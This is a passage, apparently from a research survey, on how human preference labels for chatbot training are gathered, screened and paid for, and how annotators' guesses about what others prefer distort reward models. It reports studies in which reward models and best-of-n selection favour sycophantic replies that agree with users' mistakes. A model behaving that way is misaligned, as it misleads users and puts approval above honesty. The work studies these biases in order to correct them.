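Pandita and colleagues then removed 25 annotators whose answers agreed least with everyone else's, which naturally raised agreement. They acknowledge that this kind of filtering removes disagreement along with poor work, because it doesn't distinguish careless annotators from those with unusual opinions. After the removal, seven of the results for people's own views lost statistical significance and seven others gained it, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers therefore caution against taking the significance tests at face value.

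### Two ways to judge the same AI replies

Unlike those annotators, the ones in Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) judged chatbot replies. The study varied the format of the question but not whose preference it asked about. It used 720 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training chatbots. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course rated each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, saw both replies and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Two people judged each pair, and the same people used both formats.

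The two formats look interchangeable. A company could turn ratings into choices by picking whichever reply has the higher rating, and two annotators agreed with each other about as often either way:

| Comparison | Same preference | Same preference, or at least one "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, both choosing between replies | 59% | 81% |
| Two annotators, both rating replies separately | 54% | 86% |
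| One annotator, choosing and then rating or the reverse | 60% | 88% |

The last row is surprising because an annotator's choices matched the same person's ratings only about as often as they matched another person's choices. In 12% of cases, annotators preferred one reply when they saw the two together but rated the other higher when they saw them separately. Changing the format also changed which pairs people disagreed about. About 10% of ratings and 13% of choices showed strong disagreement between annotators, but only about a quarter of these cases showed it in both formats.

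Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. For example, an annotator might give both replies 4 out of 5 for accuracy, then choose the friendlier one when forced to compare. But ordinary inconsistency could produce the same figures. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate inconsistency from the effect of the format. Annotators might also have agreed with themselves only 60% of the time if they had chosen between the same replies twice.

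It also leaves open whose preferences the annotators reported. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept the instructions general, asking people to judge "quality" without defining it. One annotator could have chosen the reply they would like to receive, while another chose the reply they thought most users would like. Either could also have switched between these readings from one format to the next.

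### What a gap between the two answers leaves open

When people give one answer for themselves and another for someone else, it shows that they can tell the two apart if asked. It doesn't show which answer they would have given if the researcher had asked only one question. For example, a Democrat who finds a comment harmless but thinks Republicans would be offended might mark it or leave it unmarked if simply told to mark offensive comments.

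As with repeated questions, people asked for both answers may make them differ because they think they are supposed to, or keep them the same to look consistent. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking each question of different people, as Chung and colleagues did, but then they can't tell which individuals would have given two different answers.

None of the annotation studies described here compares annotators' own choices between AI replies with their predictions of other people's choices. *SP-Rank* includes both votes and predictions, but its questions have factual answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev used AI replies but didn't ask for predictions. The direct evidence in these studies is therefore about faces and political comments, and applying it to the annotator who chooses the polite reply because "people will prefer it" requires a further inference.

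A researcher could take that step by randomly dividing annotators into three groups and showing them all the same pairs of replies. One group would choose the reply they would rather receive, another would choose the reply they think most users would prefer, and the third would see only the usual instruction to pick the better reply. Suppose 40% of the first group choose the polite reply to the novelist, 80% of the second and 60% of the third. If each person in the third group was answering one of the other two questions, and the groups were otherwise alike, the share $q$ who were answering for users would satisfy

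$$0.4(1-q)+0.8q=0.6,$$

so $q$ would be one half.

The calculation could still be wrong. Annotators in the third group might have weighed their own taste against users' wishes in every answer, or used a third standard, such as the company's guidelines. If the first two groups had chosen the polite reply equally often, the equation would have no single solution, and the researcher could not tell how the third group had read the question.

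## How preference data for AI are collected

If a company tells annotators only to pick the better reply, they have to decide for themselves whose preference to report. Many projects give them more guidance. Written instructions may mention a user or a company standard, and annotators can also learn what a company wants from how it chooses, pays and dismisses them.

### Working to the developer's standard

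In an early example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected preference data to train InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and ranking nine replies produced 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone else would have read the task differently.

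Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the models to the annotators' preferences but also "to our preferences", because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also selected annotators who tended to agree with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, though the final choice was subjective. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts and asked them for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

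The test for annotators was demanding, given that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Annotators who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group who had not taken the test. The second group may have had easier comparisons, but these figures are not evidence that the test selected people who shared a single standard.

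The written instructions point to several different people. While collecting training data, the researchers asked annotators to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, and to put helpfulness to that user first. For the final evaluations they usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and their instructions included these tests:

- A helpful reply follows the user's intention.
- If two replies are similarly helpful but could do different kinds of harm, the worse one is the one more likely to harm an end user.
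- In borderline cases, annotators should ask which reply they would rather receive themselves from a customer assistant.

Annotators guess what someone else would prefer in the first test and report their own preference in the last. An annotator who dislikes flattery could therefore follow the instructions both times by choosing the polite comment on the novel in the first test and the blunt one in the last.

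Guessing what users wanted was also difficult. Annotators marked about 8% of the prompts in one test set as "User intent is unclear", a property listed on their instruction sheet, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) quotes. They could not see where a customer would use a reply, either. The researchers at first asked them whether each reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

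The researchers suspect that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what is known. An annotator who found hedging tiresome could still have rewarded it to follow those instructions.

### Relying on annotators' intuition

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had online workers converse with an AI system and choose between pairs of replies. In ordinary conversations, the workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so their choice does not mean that they liked it.

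Coyne quotes the researchers as saying that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They judged workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether they agreed about which reply was better. They banned only a few workers, for very poor work. Workers therefore had little to gain by guessing which reply the researchers or their colleagues would choose. The researchers did give them some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel.

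These workers wrote the user's side of the conversation, so they could judge a reply by whether it helped them. But a worker who has not written a novel can still ask for comments on one, and then has to imagine what a novelist would find helpful. The instruction to choose the more helpful reply doesn't specify whether workers should judge by what helps them or by what would help the user they are imagining.

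*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a later audit of the dataset, reports gaps in coverage, poorly defined concepts and quality problems. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices in this dataset and another, PKU-SafeRLHF, with explicit principles for how a chatbot should behave. They conclude that annotators had too much freedom and often used it arbitrarily. Someone who chooses against a principle may be careless, but they may also have different tastes or a particular user in mind. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" themselves, so such a choice was not necessarily a mistake.

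In PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, the annotators were also the users. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with chatbots and rated the replies. People rating answers to questions they wanted to ask don't need to imagine what another user would prefer. They are asked for their own preferences, though, as in any survey, they may still wonder what the researchers hope for.

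### Judging for someone else

Other projects ask annotators to judge what someone else would prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked annotators, who earned $12 an hour, to compare pairs of conversations between two language models. One model played a customer with a particular personality trait, such as extraversion or disagreeableness, and the other played an assistant that took hotel or restaurant bookings. Annotators chose the assistant that the simulated customer would find more satisfying, or answered that the two were about the same. They were told to consider tone, clarity and how well the assistant suited the customer's way of talking, but not whether the booking succeeded.

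Two people judged each of the 175 pairs, and they gave the same answer 47.4% of the time. Chance agreement, calculated from the reported kappa, would be about 35%. When neither person called a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. So these annotators agreed only weakly about what the user would like.

Two language models did the same task and agreed with the annotators 59% of the time on average. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are reliable judges. But there was no real user whose opinion could be compared with either set of answers, and the researchers describe the answers as observers' judgements of presumed satisfaction. The annotators and the models may agree and both be wrong about what would satisfy a user, just as Democrats and Independents often made the same mistakes about what would offend Republicans.

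A judge's preference between answers can depend heavily on the user the judge has in mind. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, about how they try out AI models. Nearly all looked for correct answers, but 59% also looked for clarity and 41% for fit with the way they worked. The researchers then had language models compare solutions to programming problems from the viewpoints of users with different levels of experience. In one match-up on the original problems, the same system won 3% of comparisons when the judge was choosing for a beginner and 91% when it was choosing for an advanced user.

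These were models' guesses, so they don't show that real beginners and experts differ this much. But if human annotators guess in a similar way, a project that doesn't specify the user could get either result, depending on whom the annotators picture.

Developers also train AI on models' judgements instead of annotators', which Coyne calls a major new trend. In one version, Constitutional AI, designers write a list of principles and a language model decides which reply fits them better. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model considers one principle at a time. This method has no annotators to guess what the company wants, but the company still decides whose standards go on the list. In a variant, a representative group from outside the company chooses the principles.

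### When a guess is the right answer

Whether "people will prefer it" is a good reason for choosing a reply depends on the annotator's role. Coyne's three roles (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority) call for different people and different ways of treating disagreement. The last column applies his distinctions to the annotator in the example:

| Role | Whom to hire | What disagreement suggests | Choosing a reply because "people will prefer it" |
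|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has made a mistake | Correct, if the designers want what people prefer |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Someone has probably made a mistake | Wrong, unless the fact is what people prefer |
| Evidence about a community's view | A representative pool, or good judges of opinion | The community is divided | Wrong in a representative pool, correct for judges of opinion |
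| Authority | A random or representative group | The group is divided | Wrong |

When annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, a company pays them to report what they expect the designers to prefer, and the designers are free to overrule annotators who report their own preferences instead.

When annotators have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave, asking them is pointless if they answer with what they expect others to prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 representative annotators want chatbots to be blunt, but half of those 60 vote for courtesy because they think most people want it. Courtesy wins 70 to 30, and the company can claim public support for a policy that most of the annotators opposed.

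Coyne places InstructGPT under the first role, mainly because its researchers wrote about aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators for agreement. The fit is imperfect because the same passage also names the annotators' and customers' preferences. He places Anthropic's project under the second role because Anthropic valued workers' independent judgement. His examples of the third role include "jury learning", a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues that lets a developer choose which groups of people determine a system's verdicts, and in what proportions.

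When a project mixes roles, one part of it can work against another, which Coyne calls self-defeat. He thinks this happened to a minor degree at Anthropic, where discussing hard cases with the researchers may have made workers' judgement less independent, although he accepts that the discussions may have been necessary. He also objects that OpenAI selected people both for agreeing with its researchers and for being able to recognise what different groups find offensive. This objection is weaker, because he accepts elsewhere that designers may simply want their system to follow a community's judgement, in which case they need annotators who know what the community thinks.

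He is more worried about misattribution, in which a company misdescribes its annotators' role. For example, it might remove the people who disagreed with its staff, then say that a representative group decided how its chatbot should behave. This would shift responsibility for the chatbot onto people who had little say.

Coyne's remedy is to divide annotation into separate questions and give each to suitable people. Experts could check the dose of a medicine, and a representative pool could report what its community finds offensive. A representative group could decide whether a chatbot should take sides in political controversies. He would generally leave tone to the designers, on the grounds that the chatbot is their product.

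By that reasoning, OpenAI or Anthropic may decide that its chatbot should be polite, and annotators should follow that decision. But the two replies to the novelist differ in advice as well as tone, since one recommends cutting the chapter and the other recommends only tightening its opening. A single click combines a judgement about politeness with a judgement about the chapter. To follow Coyne's advice, the company would have to ask about the two separately.

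### How checks can reward the expected answer

When a company screens annotators by how often they agree with its researchers, it selects both people who share the researchers' preferences and people who guess them, and it can't distinguish the two groups by their answers. Suppose an annotator always prefers blunt replies, the researchers always prefer polite ones, and the replies differ mainly in politeness in 30 of 100 test comparisons. If the annotator reports their own preference in those 30 and agrees with the researchers on 80% of the other 70, they match on 56 comparisons and fail to meet a 75% cutoff. If they instead choose the polite reply in those 30, they match on 86 and pass.

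After hiring annotators, a company can check their work by comparing their answers with one another's or by mixing in gold questions, whose answers it has already decided. A bonus for matching other annotators pays people to agree, and a bonus for passing gold questions pays them to guess what the company thinks. Coyne argues that neither check suits a project meant to measure how a population's preferences vary, because honest people will disagree.

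Companies can also refuse to pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, each worker has an approval rate, the share of their work that requesters (the people who post tasks) have accepted. Many requesters admit only workers with very high rates. If the minimum is 97%, a worker who has completed 100 tasks can have at most three rejected.

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed about 150 MTurk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. They found that workers were very concerned about their approval rates and frustrated when requesters rejected work automatically or without giving a reason. Workers aren't paid for rejected work and can lose access to later tasks. A worker who can't tell what leads to rejection has a reason to choose the answer that seems least likely to be rejected. On a matter of taste, that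 is probably the answer the requester or most other workers would choose. The survey makes this pressure plausible, but workers may worry about rejection without changing their answers to avoid it.

Huang and colleagues also asked workers what would have helped with questions they found confusing, which often involved subjective ratings. Workers most often chose the purpose of the question (69%), followed by more context (50%) and the platform that would use the annotations (35%). Huang and colleagues treat this information as a way to make tasks clearer, and it would help annotators who are supposed to apply someone else's standard. In a survey of people's own tastes, however, it could tell people what the researcher hopes to find, as the hints did in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments.

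Some projects use approval rates to decide who can take part. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset about the safety of AI-generated images that aims to capture different groups' views. Its participants came from Prolific, another online platform, and needed an approval rate of at least 95. Such a minimum keeps out many careless workers. But if earlier researchers rejected honest answers because they were unusual, it will also keep out some of the people who gave them.

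A project that wants a representative group also needs to know who its annotators are. In the MTurk survey, 52% of workers said that questions about their age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 42% said the same of questions about gender. Most said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to invade their privacy. If workers on other platforms do the same, a group may be less representative than its reported demographics suggest.

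### Why companies check anyway

Huang and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%, but still discarded 59 of their 207 responses as spam or incomplete. A company that doesn't check its responses could train a chatbot partly on answers clicked at random.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that tired or unskilled annotators will save effort by answering at random unless someone monitors them. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Preferences have no true label, so some of this apparent noise may be honest disagreement.

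Their model assumes that each label is either careful or random. If 80% of careful annotators would choose the polite reply and a quarter of labels are random, the polite reply gets $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.5=72.5\%$ of the choices. Random labels move the result toward an even split, but if annotators answer with what they expect others to prefer, the result moves toward that expectation, which may be further from an even split than their own preferences are.

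A company can look for random clicking by comparing annotators' judgments with an expert's on some of the same replies. Liu and colleagues consider this a poor method for preferences, because an expert and a careful annotator can legitimately disagree. They propose testing whether each annotator's own answers are consistent instead.

A simplified example shows how much this can help. Suppose careful annotators have stable tastes but agree with the expert only 70% of the time. If they start answering a fifth of the questions at random, their agreement with the expert falls from 70% to 66%, which the company could easily miss, but their agreement with their own earlier answers on repeated questions falls from 100% to 82%. Real people are less consistent, so the advantage would be smaller.

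A self-consistency check, which repeats a question to the same annotator, also suits a company that wants people's own preferences, because annotators can pass without sharing anyone else's taste. But annotators who consistently choose what they expect others to prefer will pass too, and so will those who always choose the longer reply.

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on a check. A company could pay a fixed bonus to annotators who reach some threshold, or it could raise pay steadily with the quality it measures. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each annotator is. If $n$ is the number of answers checked and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much one check reveals about carefulness, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

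$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for a fixed bonus,}\qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n}\ \text{ for steadily rising pay.}$$

Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. No other kind of contract can shrink the loss faster than steadily rising pay. These results apply when there are many checks, so a bonus may still do well in a small project. Workers also have to believe they will get the money. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73% said bonuses made them try harder, but some added that this was true only if the requester had a good reputation.

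The model assumes that annotators misreport only by answering at random, so it leaves out those who work hard to predict the expert's answer. If a company pays for agreement with an expert, such an annotator could earn more than one who carefully reports an unusual taste, and steadily rising pay would reward every extra match. A company that wants annotators' own preferences should therefore worry less about how the bonus rises with the score than about which check produces the score. Gold questions can also be fairly safe if their answers hardly depend on taste, for example when one of the two replies is about a different subject.

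### What developers disclose

The InstructGPT and Anthropic projects date from 2022, and outsiders cannot easily tell how closely current practice resembles them. For *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth read OpenAI's public technical reports, product documentation and system cards (the documents that accompany new models) from 2017 onwards. They conclude that companies do not currently disclose enough about RLHF for outsiders to assess whether deployed systems reflect a range of values.

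D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it decides what a chatbot may produce. They find that it falls short of several basic survey standards. Developers do not adequately establish that their questions measure what they are meant to, or define the population their raters represent. There are similar weaknesses in how developers combine and interpret the answers. Their close reading covers OpenAI's documents, so it is stronger evidence about that company than about the industry.

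D'Alonzo and colleagues say that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. Buyl and colleagues say nearly the reverse, that annotators typically get limited instructions and have too much freedom. The two groups studied different material, but both descriptions can also be true of one project. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. A chatbot could list possible illnesses, send the user to a doctor or offer reassurance. Instructions to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety do not establish which goal matters most. If the company then checks the annotator's choice against its own answer, the annotator is free to interpret the instructions but may be penalised for interpreting them differently from the company. An annotator who wants to keep the job therefore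 has reason to guess what the company wants.

To judge how likely annotators in a given dataset were to report what they expected others to prefer, a reader would need to see the exact instructions, the rules for selecting and removing annotators, and the criteria for bonuses and rejections. Some academic projects publish part of this information. *Whose View of Safety?*, for instance, lists the recruitment options that the researchers chose on Prolific. These show that the group labelled "EastAsian" could include people who identified themselves as Middle Eastern, so readers cannot rely on the label alone to know whose views the data represent.

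Even detailed disclosure may not reveal whose preferences annotators reported. Ouyang and colleagues published their screening criteria and long extracts from their instructions, but readers cannot tell from these how often annotators chose the reply they would rather receive and how often they guessed at the user's intention. To find out, a developer would have to ask annotators for their reasons, or ask them both which reply they would prefer and which they think the user would want.

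## What mixed answers do to a reward model

Developers train a reward model on annotators' choices, not on their reasons, so an expectation-based answer has exactly the same effect on it as an own-preference answer. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse. The developers already have the choices, and they look for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the model incurs a penalty of

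$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))}},$$

which is close to zero if the chosen reply has a much higher score and large if it has a much lower one. If a share $p$ of annotators choose reply A over reply B, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of exactly $p$. The learned gap is then

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

### A constructed example

Suppose a large number of annotators compare the polite reply to the novelist with the blunt one. Some report their own preference. The others choose the polite reply because they expect most people to choose it, whatever they like themselves. The numbers are hypothetical:

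| Prefer the polite reply | Answer by expectation | Choose the polite reply | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Nobody | 60% | 0.405 |
| 60% | Half | 80% | 1.386 |
| 40% | Nobody | 40% | −0.405 |
| 40% | One sixth | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | Half | 70% | 0.847 |

In the second row, 50 of every 100 annotators choose the polite reply because they expect others to prefer it, and 30 of the other 50 choose it because they like it. The reward model still gives a higher score to the reply that most annotators prefer, but the gap between the two scores is more than three times as large as it should be.

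In the last three rows, most annotators prefer the blunt reply but everyone expects the polite one to win, a case of pluralistic ignorance. The majority label changes from blunt to polite once more than one sixth of the annotators answer by expectation. If 45% preferred the polite reply instead of 40%, there would be a tie when one in eleven answered by expectation.

The usual test of a reward model would not reveal the problem. Developers set aside some comparisons and check how often the model gives a higher score to the reply that annotators chose. The model would match 60% of the choices in the first row and 80% in the second, so the mixed answers would look like better data. It would match 70% of the choices in the last row, but only 40% of the annotators' preferences.

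The size of the gap matters because developers next adjust the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving too far from how the model wrote before. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that if this step works perfectly, increasing the score gap by $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either reply, and $\lambda=0.5$. It would then write the polite reply 69% of the time with the scores from the first row, and 94% of the time with those from the second. If only 40% of annotators preferred the polite reply, the model would write it 31% of the time if all annotators answered honestly, but 84% of the time if half of them answered by expectation.

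### Why more annotators do not remove the error

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with a different problem. They suspect that annotators who work under stress come to prefer emotionally reassuring replies, though they have no data on whether this happens. Their algebra applies equally well to expectation-based answers. If the share choosing a reply would normally be $p_0$, and a fraction $f$ of the answers come from people whose probability of choosing it is higher by $\delta$, the recorded share is

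$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of annotators. In the last row of the table, $f=0.5$ and $\delta=0.6$, so the polite reply's share is 30 percentage points too high no matter how many people the company hires.

Independent errors that are equally likely to favour either reply tend to cancel out in a large sample. Random clicking does not cancel out, but it can't turn a minority into a majority. If half of the annotators in the example clicked at random and the rest reported their own preference, 45% would choose the polite reply and the blunt one would still win.

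When some annotators answer by expectation, a larger sample can make the wrong result more likely. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer the polite reply, but a quarter of all annotators choose it because they expect others to prefer it, whatever their own preference. The polite reply then gets 55% of the choices on average. The blunt reply, which most annotators prefer, would still win about 38% of the time with nine annotators, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001.

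Annotators who share a chat room, a vendor or a set of guidelines may also make the same guesses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research to illustrate the effect on a sample. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within a group is only 0.1, their answers are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the average error, but it makes the error harder to measure.

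A reward model also applies what it learns from one comparison to others. If thousands of annotators expect users to like politeness, the model can learn to score polite replies higher, even on prompts that nobody has judged.

### How a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones

Guessing what others will choose can produce near-unanimous answers, which have a disproportionate effect on a reward model's scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce people's choices exactly, the average score gap between two kinds of reply depends on the average of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ over the comparisons between them, not on how many comparisons each kind wins. Here $p$ is the share of people who choose the first kind of reply in a given comparison.

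For example, suppose annotators compare one blunt reply with each of ten polite ones. In nine comparisons, 40% choose the polite reply, so it scores 0.405 lower than the blunt one. In the tenth, 99% choose the polite reply because it looks like the obvious answer, so it scores 4.595 higher. The polite replies then score about 0.09 higher on average, even though most annotators chose the blunt reply in nine of the ten comparisons.

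Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

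The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others. Selecting replies by score can therefore amplify a bias in the scores.

This experiment does not show why the reward models favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may choose a reply that feels supportive even if they don't share the user's belief. Some may do so because they expect the user to want support. But annotators may also share the user's mistake and so prefer a reply that agrees with it.

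For this second reason, they conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies. Letting people judge answers to their own questions spares them from guessing what another user wants, but if they are right, it may also reward a chatbot for repeating people's mistakes.

### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent annotators

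Two recent studies examined unreliable preference data, but neither asked annotators what they expected other people to choose. In the first, Ghafouri and colleagues investigated how often annotators have a genuine preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated their own conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases.

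Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect on a dataset using another collection of ratings, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by topic and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five people and used the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful.

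The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Verdicts flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%. The 13.19 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

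The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so removing the others would make the data stricter as well as less noisy. It is unclear whether the remaining data would be more accurate, because the prompts on a single topic ranged from mild to severe. An annotator who carefully distinguished between them could look less consistent than one who rated them all as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

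Filtering out inconsistent annotators could make the problem worse by raising the share who report what they expect others to prefer. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators always choose the reply they expect users to like, and the other 60 report their own preferences. If half of those 60 answer too inconsistently to pass the filter, the company will keep 70 people, and the first group's share will rise from 40% to 57%.

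### What happens when researchers swap the choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. The method came from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice such a switch and defend an option they had rejected. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. After some comparisons, they saw a new page with one reply, labeled as the one they had selected, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

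Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of their four. One participant chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The original choices may still have been meaningful. The text was unfamiliar, the two replies were no longer side by side, and people may have trusted the website more than their memory. Some explanations described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But the experiment is good evidence that asking annotators to explain a choice is a weak check on whether the dataset recorded it correctly. Someone who can convincingly explain a choice they never made might also explain an answer based on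 what they expect others to prefer as if it were their own preference.

The second part of the study measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, rather than using the participants' answers, and trained two kinds of reward model on them. One had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the other had 2 billion. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a nearly even comparison loses half its gap when 25% of labels are wrong, a figure between the two results.

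The models' accuracy on ordinary test comparisons changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and was still above 61% when 30% were wrong. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. When half of the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen replies no better than random ones. The corrupted reward model nevertheless gave its choices higher scores as the number of replies increased.

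Random reversals and expectation-based answers affect the score gap differently. Reversals shrink the gap, and they change which reply scores higher only if they affect more than half of the labels. If annotators all expect the same reply to win, expectation-based answers can change which reply scores higher when only a sixth of people give them, and they can also widen the gap. A company that monitored the gap for bad data might notice random reversals but mistake expectation-based answers for a clear preference.

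Wu also found that reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when the reversed labels came from the closest comparisons. People who have only a slight preference are probably the most willing to defer to what they think others want. If so, answers based on expectations would be most common in the comparisons where wrong labels do the most damage to a reward model, though the experiment did not test this.

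### When a product needs predictions

A company could reply that it is building a chatbot for its users, not its annotators, so annotators who choose what users will like are giving it what it needs. This is reasonable, because annotators' tastes can be a poor guide to other people's. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict which reply people chose in seven datasets, after controlling for length. Informal language raised a reply's chance of being chosen by 7 percentage points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 in PRISM. The datasets contain different prompts and replies, so the difference may not come entirely from people's tastes. But a company whose users resemble Reddit's could get the wrong result by asking PRISM's annotators what they like.

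Predictions have errors of their own. Let $u$ be the share of users who prefer the polite reply, $a$ the share of annotators who do, and $b$ the average error when annotators predict $u$ as a percentage. If $n$ annotators answer independently and $s$ is the spread of their predictions, the expected squared errors are

$$(a-u)^2+\frac{a(1-a)}{n}\ \text{ for their own tastes,}\qquad b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}\ \text{ for their predictions.}$$

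With many annotators, individual errors average out, so predictions are better than annotators' own preferences if the error that annotators share is smaller than the difference between their tastes and users' tastes. Suppose 70% of users prefer the polite reply but only 40% of annotators do, and the annotators predict 80% on average. Their predictions are off by 10 points and their own tastes by 30, so the company should ask for predictions.

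If the annotators are a representative sample of users, $a$ equals $u$ and the advantage of predictions disappears as the sample grows. With the same average error of 10 points and a spread of 20, predictions would be better with fewer than 17 annotators and worse with more. Predictions do well in small samples because each one estimates the whole group's preferences, while a click records only one annotator's choice.

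It is uncertain whether annotators can predict users this well. People have predicted elections well, but they have been bad at predicting another political group's views on offensive comments. If annotators all rely on the same stereotype of users, hiring more of them will not correct the resulting error.

The wording of the prediction question can also make the reward model overstate the majority's preference. If 70% of users prefer a polite reply to a blunt one, the correct score gap is 0.847. Suppose the company asks annotators which reply most users will prefer, and 95% of them get it right. The reward model will learn a gap of 2.944, which would be correct if 95% of users preferred the polite reply. To preserve the minority's share, the company should ask annotators to estimate the percentage of users who prefer each reply and train the model on the average estimate.

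Even if a company could predict users' choices perfectly, its duty to other people may be a better guide for training. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. When the researchers changed the labels on the harmful examples, a standard measure of safety improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

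### Asking for the right answer, or for both

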